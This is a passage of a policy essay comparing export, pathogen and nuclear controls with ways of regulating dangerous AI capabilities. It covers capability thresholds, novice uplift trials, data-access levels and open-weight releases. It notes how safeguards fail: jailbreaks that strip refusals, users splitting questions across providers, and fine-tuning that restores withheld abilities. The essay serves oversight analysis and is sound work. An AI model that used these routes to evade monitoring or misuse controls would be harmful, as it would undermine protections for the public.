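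For AI, the closest substitute for the Convention's limit on a holder's stock is probably a limit on the level of detail in an answer. A developer could restrict each answer to what the user's stated purpose requires. A doctor treating a poisoned patient, for example, needs to know the symptoms and the antidote, but not how to make the poison. This would help most when the harmless and harmful purposes need different information.

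### Two identical questions

People with different purposes can need the same information. Suppose two customers ask a model, "How long does leaked chlorine stay dangerous in a closed room?" One is a safety engineer at a waterworks who wants to know when staff can return after an accident. The other is the weapon customer, who is planning an attack.

A purpose test permits the engineer's request and prohibits the attacker's, but the developer receives the same words from both. It can answer both and give some help to an attack, or refuse both and leave the engineer to look elsewhere. A wrong decision matters little here because the answer is in ordinary safety guidance. It would matter more if the question were harder and the answer difficult to find.

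A developer could require each customer to tell the model why they want the information, but a customer who wanted to make a weapon would claim to work at a waterworks. An OPCW inspector could check the same claim from a company by looking for pipes, pumps and water, but the developer has only the customer's text, which may be false.

A purpose test can still work in criminal law after the event, when prosecutors might find the weapon customer's notes, purchases and other conversations and use them to prove what he intended. The developer has to judge his purpose within seconds, usually without any of that evidence.

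### Logs and declarations

The best reply is that the OPCW cannot observe intent directly either. It relies on declarations that it can check against other evidence, and an AI developer could do something similar. The engineer could verify her identity and employer and declare the kind of work she does, as applicants to trusted-access programmes already do. The developer could then compare her use of the model with her declaration.

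A pattern of requests often reveals more than any single request. The engineer might go on to ask about alarms and ventilation, while the weapon customer might ask about crowds and avoiding the police. Jogalekar warns that a user can build up dangerous knowledge from questions that each look innocent, which is a good reason to examine them together.

Members of the OPCW's working group similarly called for long-term monitoring across separate sessions, after a Google DeepMind researcher described tools that look for signs of malicious intent over time. The group is also studying which "red flags or anomalies" could reveal misuse of AI systems, and which existing AI rules the OPCW could build on.

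Monitoring every request would intrude on the privacy of people whose requests are harmless. A developer could limit close monitoring to the most sensitive subjects, but would then have to recognise those subjects reliably.

Logs would be a weaker check than treaty declarations. Governments declare their trade in scheduled chemicals to the OPCW, which can notice when an exporter's figures do not match an importer's. AI developers normally see only their own logs. The weapon customer could split his questions between two companies' models, and neither company would see the pattern unless they shared information.

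The OPCW also sends inspectors to check what governments and companies report. An AI developer's checks on its customers would likewise need an outside inspector, who would test whether the developer investigates suspicious accounts and closes them when it should. But a customer seeking a weapon could run an open-weight model on his own computer, leaving no log for anyone else to examine.

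## Defining a dangerous capability precisely enough to control it

Every hazard control must define what it covers clearly enough that two inspectors would agree on whether an item is included. Otherwise, a company cannot tell what its duties are, and a court will hesitate to punish it for neglecting them. Traffic law shows three ways to write such a definition. A legislature can ban a named vehicle, set a speed limit, or forbid dangerous driving.

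A rule can define a danger by list, by proxy or by effect. A traffic law that bans named vehicles uses a list, as the select-agent rules do. A speed limit uses a proxy, which is something an inspector can measure that usually goes along with the danger. The tonnes of a chemical that a plant makes and the computing power used to train an AI model are also proxies. A ban on dangerous driving defines the offence by its effect.

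Lists are the clearest kind of definition but the slowest to change, and a slightly altered molecule can fall outside one, as the Novichok cases showed. A numerical proxy is almost as clear, and a regulator can usually change a number faster than governments can negotiate a list. But people can stay just under the number, and it becomes less useful if its link to the danger weakens. A definition by effect rarely needs updating, and nobody can escape it by altering a molecule or renaming a product. But it is less clear, because somebody has to predict or measure the effect, and experts may disagree.

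### Pathogens by name

The select agent rules list organisms by name and also cover modified versions, so an engineered strain of anthrax is still a select agent. But the rules can miss a dangerous organism made from an unlisted one. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that mousepox with one added immune-system gene could kill even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people and is not a select agent, but the same modification might work on a virus that does infect people, and an inspector could not identify that virus from a list of names.

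A separate federal policy on risky research had a similar gap. From 2014 it covered seven kinds of experiment, but only if they used one of 15 named agents. The Associated Press's *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) noted that the viruses behind SARS and MERS were not among them.

### Seven outcomes

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced that policy and its successors. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes:

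- making a biological agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The outcomes are mostly old. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, traces them to a 2004 report on dual-use biology. The main change is that they now apply to any biological agent, including mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

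The policy calls research "dangerous" if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society. A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could produce one of the outcomes. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes anything technically possible but highly unlikely. Research in this second category can still receive federal money if an independent review body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

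Suppose a laboratory wants to grow an influenza virus in a new type of cell to make a vaccine. Viruses adapt to the cells they grow in, so the change might alter which tissues the virus can infect. If a university committee sees a substantial risk of this, it has to treat the project as banned. If it sees only a non-trivial likelihood, the project goes to federal review, and if it thinks the change is highly unlikely, the work can go ahead. The policy gives no number for any of these phrases. If the committee judges wrongly, the university can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

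The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) complained that the definitions are broad and the line between dangerous and potential research is ambiguous. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Two years earlier he had given the previous policy an A minus, and Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quote him calling it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the guidance before it.

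Wain-Hobson replies that no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do, so someone has to judge the grey areas case by case. He is right about lists, but his reply does not answer the complaint, because in this policy the grey area lies exactly between research the government may fund and research it may not. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for applying the definition. The effect would remain the legal test, but agencies would have a more measurable way to apply it.

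Companies that make DNA to order face the same problem. A federal standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to require them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

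### Designs that stay on a computer

The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The White House convened a group to monitor AI in biology rather than banning funding for its use, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

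Drawing the line there is reasonable, because a sequence stored on a disk cannot infect anyone and an inspector can easily distinguish computer work from laboratory work. But the line leaves out the step where AI models may help most. A published design could also be an "information hazard", which the policy itself counts among the harms to society.

The ban does cover computational work that involves a country, institution or person of concern to the US government. The same design could therefore receive federal money in Boston but not in a country on the government's list. This rule closely resembles export law's use of nationality and has little to do with how dangerous the design is.

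The policy also works mainly through grants, so a company that takes no federal money can ignore it for now. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will explore rules for privately funded research.

### Canada's mixture

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act combines a list with a risk assessment. Its schedules name pathogens, and anyone who works with one generally needs a licence. The act also covers any unlisted pathogen that falls into Risk Group 2, 3 or 4. A pathogen's risk group depends on how seriously it harms a person, how much it threatens public health and whether effective treatment exists.

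A Canadian laboratory that engineers a new organism must therefore work out its risk group, even though the schedules don't list it. Two laboratories might still reach different answers, but only about unfamiliar organisms, because the schedules already classify the familiar ones. The American policy lacks this advantage, since a university must assess even a well-known organism against all seven outcomes.

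### Counting computing power

For AI models, the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The former export entry for model weights, 4E091, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. Compute is easier to agree on than other properties of a model because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran.

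But the danger depends on what a model can do, which training compute measures only indirectly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving roughly every eight months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a 10^26 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Distillation can also transfer abilities to a smaller model.

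Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run the model, and that power affected Mythos Preview's results in the cyberattack tests.

A regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold, but would then catch more and more harmless models. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute works best as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer testing. That is sensible, provided that nobody treats a model under the threshold as safe.

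### Capability thresholds

Developers' capability thresholds define danger by effect. Under the policy of Anthropic, a model that crosses one needs stricter protections against misuse and theft.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. For cyberattacks, High includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

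OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It first treated a model as High in cyberattack capability in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. In September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has applied the CB-1 protections since May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage.

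Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026 and calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon.

Two weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The system card, Anthropic's report on its tests, states that Mythos 5 without model safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that it has not crossed CB-2. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the old wording. The new wording may well describe the worst danger better, but an AI developer writes the threshold, tests its own model against it and sells the model, whereas a laboratory cannot rewrite the select agent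 list shortly before an inspection.

The definitions also depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which are no more precise than the July policy's "substantial risk". How well the definitions work depends on the tests used to apply them.

### From exam questions to a laboratory

Knowledge tests are the cheapest way to assess a dangerous capability. On the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. Two inspectors who run the same test on the same model will get similar scores, but the test does not measure whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

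In a task trial, the model has to do the work itself, as in the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks. In biology, a tester can ask a model to plan an experiment or choose DNA fragments, but a person still has to handle the cells.

A randomised trial with novices comes closest to what High and CB-1 describe. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

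The participants had five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though that difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI models also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

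So few people finished that the main comparison is weak. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced success, made little difference, or increased it enough to worry about.

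Two inspectors could use this trial to reach different conclusions about whether these models give novices "meaningful" help. One could cite the main result and say no, while the other could cite the pooled estimate and say probably. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these models and users, but it cannot settle whether the help is "meaningful" because the threshold has no number. The trial also took eight weeks to run and six more months to publish, and by then developers had released newer models.

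### Why tests can miss a capability

Weak elicitation, where testers or users fail to get a model's best work out of it, is one of several errors that make a model look safer than it is. Participants in the novice trial had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

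Refusals lower a public product's score, but jailbreaks can remove those refusals. A threshold should therefore apply to the model with its safeguards switched off, as they were in the novice trial.

Fine-tuning can give a model new abilities after it has been tested. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, so it performed poorly on human viruses. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe how some of them later fine-tuned it on human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Anyone can download Evo 2's weights, so a test of the original release would not cover versions that others fine-tune.

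A capability may also appear only when a model uses specialised tools. In the novice trial, the AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Newer biology software makes fewer such errors. A general-purpose model that can operate this software might complete a step it previously failed, even if neither the model nor the software would cross a threshold alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that biological models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so any refusal has to come from the general-purpose model or from outside controls.

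Knowledge tests can err in the other direction and overstate what a novice could do with a good answer. A cautious regulator might accept that error, but would then restrict some models that add little danger.

### Restricting the data instead

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) proposes restricting the few kinds of new data from which a model would learn the most about making a pathogen more dangerous. This could work because dangerous biological models depend on data. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect AI tools for biology to keep learning from large datasets.

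The companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 holds the vast majority of it and has no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Level 2 covers traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics, and level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses that infect humans. Level 4 covers data on variants worse than the natural virus.

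The controls tighten with each level. At level 1 a data provider would keep access logs and look for unusual downloads. At level 3 a researcher would need approval for a particular use, and would run code on the data inside a secure computing environment from which only checked results could be taken. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as universities. Researchers would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal them. The board would lift restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak.

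Access to a dataset is much easier to check than what a model might do. But somebody still has to classify the data, and the proposal defines each level by what the data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier research policies for using the same phrase, because it leaves too much to local judgement. They want the board to translate the levels into exact viral families, types of measurement and quantities. This would turn a definition based on effects into a list and a proxy that inspectors could use.

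The levels also rest on an acknowledged assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does will matter more than its sequence alone, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Leaving data out of training is not reliable either. Removing viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a protein model, made it worse at virus-related tasks, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that testers still got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial prompts in a large fraction of attempts.

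The proposal's biggest limitation is that it covers only new data, and human virus sequences like those used to fine-tune Evo 2 have been public for years.

### A small biology model

Suppose a start-up trains a model with one billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) on a trillion units of genetic sequence, then fine-tunes it on laboratory measurements of which mutations help a respiratory virus escape antibodies. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which gives about 6 × 10^21 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The start-up's model would fall below both, at less than a ten-thousandth of the general threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it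 would also cover most language models in use today.

A list of named models would miss a start-up's model until a regulator had heard of it. After that, the start-up could retrain the model with a few changes and release it under another name.

A definition by effect fits the model well in principle, since defeating immunity is one of the July policy's seven outcomes. The developers' own thresholds fit less well, because the likely user is a trained virologist, so a trial with novices would reveal little, and because the model cannot replace a specialist throughout a weapon's development. The most direct test would be to build the viruses it proposes and see whether they escape antibodies, but that could itself be dangerous gain-of-function research. Testers would have to use a safer, less direct test, such as checking whether the model can identify known escape variants.

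The data is the most practical place to start. If the measurements are new, they would probably belong in level 3, and the start-up would need approval before it trained anything. An inspector could confirm this from access records without predicting what the model will do.

A workable rule for AI might therefore resemble Canada's for pathogens. The law would define the danger by its effect and require developers to test for it based on their training compute or their use of certain kinds of data. A large developer would have to test because of its compute, and the start-up because of its data. The rule would still miss someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home on virus sequences that anybody can download.

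## Controls on knowledge that has been published

A government can no longer withhold anything a person needs to fine-tune an open-weight model on public virus sequences. US export controls on information generally end when it becomes public, but nuclear weapons data is restricted from the moment someone creates it and remains so even if a newspaper prints it.

### How information leaves export control

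BIS treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's editors also qualifies if the author intends it to become public. Unlike the fundamental research exclusion, the exclusion for published information applies wherever the information came from, so a company can normally end the control on its own design by posting it online.

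Harvard Law Review connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free speech and suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion against the letter of June 2026. Commerce could have objected that Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 but never published the model. That would have been awkward to argue, because Commerce's own case depended on the claim that access revealed the model's technology. If it did, Anthropic had revealed the technology to anyone who paid. Commerce could still have pointed to Anthropic's terms of use, which limit what customers may do with the model's answers.

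BIS still controls two kinds of published material. The first is some encryption software, unless it meets extra conditions. The second is files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Someone who owns such a printer can make the gun without understanding the file.

### Data that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it.

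Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Under this theory, a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own has created Restricted Data and may not freely share it.

Under current regulations, only the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. They must do so in writing and notify the public, but the notice need not give details.

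### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check the article's accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

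In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing Morland's article. The magazine had argued that the information was already public. Judge Robert Warren disagreed because the article contained concepts that he could not find in the public literature. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to recognise which ones mattered and to ask the right questions.

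Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" in developing a hydrogen bomb, although he did not think anyone could use it to build one in a basement. As an example of a blind alley, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked that the neutrons released by fission could cause further fissions, which is how a chain reaction works. No nuclear physicist noticed this for about a year. An idea that seems obvious afterwards can therefore save a weapons programme a lot of time.

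He also reasoned that someone could later correct a mistaken decision to stop an article, whereas mistakenly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban. A declassification error had left two government reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three of the bomb's key concepts. Newspapers and magazines had also printed hints. Warren kept the ban in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He held that an accidental declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the press articles contained only speculative fragments, while Morland's article was complete and accurate. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had read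 the reports.

That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* reports that the government then dropped the case and the magazine published the article in November. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

The government could still make its legal argument, because publication by a newspaper does not declassify information. But stopping one magazine from publishing no longer kept the information from anybody. The case ended before an appeals court could rule, so it is still uncertain whether the government can use the born-secret rule to stop a publication.

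### Encryption

The U.S. House of Representatives report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) covered both cryptography and Restricted Data. The government classed encryption software as a munition because strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short output of fixed length. He thought the distinction was absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle that could turn an ordinary hash function into an encryption system. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, it told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, a paper about it or a plain English version of the instructions.

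The department later dropped its claim to the paper. In 1996 the Commerce Department took over regulation of non-military encryption, and its rules exempted source code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe used this exemption to rebuild PGP, a popular encryption program, by scanning printed copies of its source code.

Bernstein had sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found the licensing scheme unconstitutional by two votes to one. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

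The government argued that source code deserved less protection than a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer. The judges replied that programmers write source code for people to read, and that some "direct functionality" does not remove its protection as speech. They gave no opinion on object code, which Snuffle did not involve.

This ruling never became a binding precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, and that the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein kept objecting to the remaining rules, but in 2003 a judge ruled that he lacked standing, the legal right to sue.

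Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that what the code does is relevant to whether the government may regulate it, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

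Under those rules, issued in January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without waiting for approval, as long as they notified the government. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption by then, and online shops depended on it. The old controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. The lawsuits added to the pressure to relax the controls, but neither appeals court ruled that the government could not regulate encryption software at all.

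### A licence to send a manuscript

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds, not from each other. Fouchier planned to publish his method in the American journal *Science*.

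Some Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier but had no law for it. A presentation on the website of UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, describes an export licence as the only instrument that seemed available. EU export rules covered applied research on dangerous pathogens but exempted basic research, and Fouchier said his was basic. He eventually applied for a licence under protest, because he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison. The government granted it in April 2012.

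Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, citing a UN Security Council resolution that obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no remaining stake in the case. The judges did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for it.

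Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy. He thought the licence requirement still applied, and that a scientist who wanted to contest it would have to go to court before applying, which could hold up a paper for years. The Dutch government also continued to tell researchers to check whether they needed a licence before publishing.

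An American virologist in Fouchier's position would probably not have needed an export licence, because sending a manuscript to a journal counts as publishing under the US exclusion. Van der Bruggen noted that under the Dutch rule, publishing in a Dutch journal might not formally be an export, even though people abroad could read the article within minutes.

The timing was a bigger weakness. Fouchier had received American funding for the project years earlier, complied with the laboratory safety rules, and announced his main result before anyone mentioned a licence. By then the government could only allow or block finished work that others already knew about. Van der Bruggen and other advisers wanted a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards, but the government rejected this in 2014.

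### Tools for breaking into computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its decisions are not legally binding, so each country must write them into its own rules. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Britain and France persuaded the group in 2013 to control tools connected with "intrusion software". The Arab uprisings had revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents.

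The group defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts data or makes the device run someone else's instructions. The control covered tools made to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

This also described much of defenders' work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. When the United States proposed its own version of the control, BIS said any such code might need a licence if a researcher sent it abroad or to a foreign national. Security companies and digital rights campaigners objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

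The proposal would have worked especially badly alongside the exclusion for published information. A researcher in Boston might have needed a licence to privately send a German manufacturer proof of a flaw in its product, but not to post the same proof online, where criminals could read it.

American negotiators failed to change the Wassenaar Arrangement's wording on intrusion software in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The member states narrowed the control on software to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Hinck doubted that these changes solved everything, because the broad definition of intrusion software remained.

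The United States put its version into effect in 2022. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that it does not cover published software and technology. For unpublished tools, a licence exception covers many sales to companies and allied governments, unless the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. The amended control relies partly on purpose, much like the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the same code can serve an attacker or a defender.

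### Are weights speech, software or a machine?

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a person who read them would learn almost nothing. The argument that weights are speech is therefore weaker than Bernstein's argument about source code, which depended on people reading his code. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning in Junger's case is more promising, since researchers publish weights so that others can test and build on their work. American courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

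Weights are closer to object code and to the firearm files that BIS still controls after publication. Someone can load either kind of file into a machine and get the dangerous result without understanding how it works. But a firearm file produces one thing, whereas the same weights can produce a poem, a tax calculation or an attack on a network. A court would probably accept a narrow rule about firearm files more readily than a licence requirement for general-purpose models.

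Weights are probably best described as software that some people also use to communicate. If courts agreed, the government could regulate their publication to some extent, but the procedure would matter a great deal. The Ninth Circuit objected to vague criteria, a lack of deadlines and a lack of court review. An is-informed letter that applies "until further notice", like the one Anthropic received, has at least the first two faults. A statute with a capability threshold, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would be easier to defend.

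Under current rules, publishing a model's weights generally removes them from export control. This may not apply to models whose licence restricts sharing, because the exclusion for published material requires that further dissemination be unrestricted. BIS could also add weights to the list of items that stay controlled after publication, which already includes certain encryption software and firearm files.

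The rule on support by US persons, § 744.6, still applies after publication, so an American engineer who knowingly fine-tuned a public model for a foreign chemical weapons programme would need a licence.

### Why a release is irreversible

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because customers had only remote access. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own download page, but it can't delete or correct the copies other people have made, even if a tester later discovers that the model can help with a weapon.

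A government could make it illegal to possess the weights, just as it is illegal to possess an unregistered select agent. This would remove them from large American websites and from companies that obey the law, but somebody planning an attack would have little reason to comply. Officials would also be unable to find out who already had the weights, as Judge Warren was with the Los Alamos reports. Download counts would not help much, since one person can pass a file to thousands.

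A regulator has good reason to test a model before its weights are published, because publication can't be undone. This is a weaker reason to delay a release indefinitely, since it applies to every publication and most do no harm.

### What a few months are worth

Controls on closed models keep a capability scarce only until an open-weight model has it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months overall. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

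Both figures are based on performance on tests, and the lag for a particular capability could be shorter or longer. An estimate for cyber tasks is weak evidence about the lag in biology. The lag would grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their weights, and might grow if they had fewer chips or could not distil closed models. It would shrink if a company published its best model.

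A delay of a few months is useful if defenders can use it to prepare. Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a new capability, and attackers get it L months after the defenders do. Attackers then have D − L months to exploit weak defences, or none if L is at least as large as D. If the software makers and hospitals affected by a set of flaws need six months to fix them, a four-month delay cuts the dangerous period to two months. If a country needs 36 months to build vaccine factories, the same delay cuts the period only to 32 months.

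The calculation assumes that defenders have the capability during the delay. The June letter initially cut them off along with everyone else, so two weeks of the delay passed without giving them an advantage. The later arrangement, which let more than 100 approved institutions use Mythos 5, was better suited to giving defenders that advantage.

Defenders can also benefit from the lag repeatedly if they get each new closed model first. They can then stay several months ahead of anyone who relies on open models, even though attackers eventually get every capability. The ban on the hydrogen bomb article delayed publication by about as long, but there is no sign that anyone used the time to prepare for the article's release.

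### Public facts and public models

Critics often argue that controlling something that is available elsewhere harms only the people who obey the control. The attacker uses the alternative, while the controlled company loses customers and its honest customers lose a tool. Encryption is the best example. US export rules had an exception for other software that was available from foreign sources, but the government did not apply it to encryption. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it said that other models could reproduce what the jailbreak had produced.

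The usual reply is that collecting public facts, explaining them and making them easy to use can add danger. Judge Warren made this argument about Morland's article. The magazine claimed that the information was easy to find, but Warren pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. That is weak evidence, because most countries could not have built one even with perfect instructions. As Warren also said, such a bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists.

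His point about expertise is stronger, and it applies better to an AI model than to a magazine article. Morland chose the relevant facts once for all readers, whereas a model can advise each user individually. A developer therefore has a poor defence in arguing that the facts are public.

"An equivalent model is public" is a much better argument. An open-weight model also selects facts, explains them and answers the next question, so assembly and guidance no longer distinguish the controlled model from the alternative. Running a large open model takes expensive hardware and some skill, but many companies offer cheap remote access to one. The useful comparison is between the help this customer could get from the controlled model and what he could get elsewhere that week for similar effort.

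On that comparison, a control is easiest to justify just after a closed model gains a new dangerous capability, and harder as open models catch up. The former export entry for weights, 4E091, allowed for this by exempting any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced open one. A better version would compare the models' results on tests of the dangerous capability and lift the restriction once an open model matched the closed one.

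## Scarcity and verification in nuclear controls

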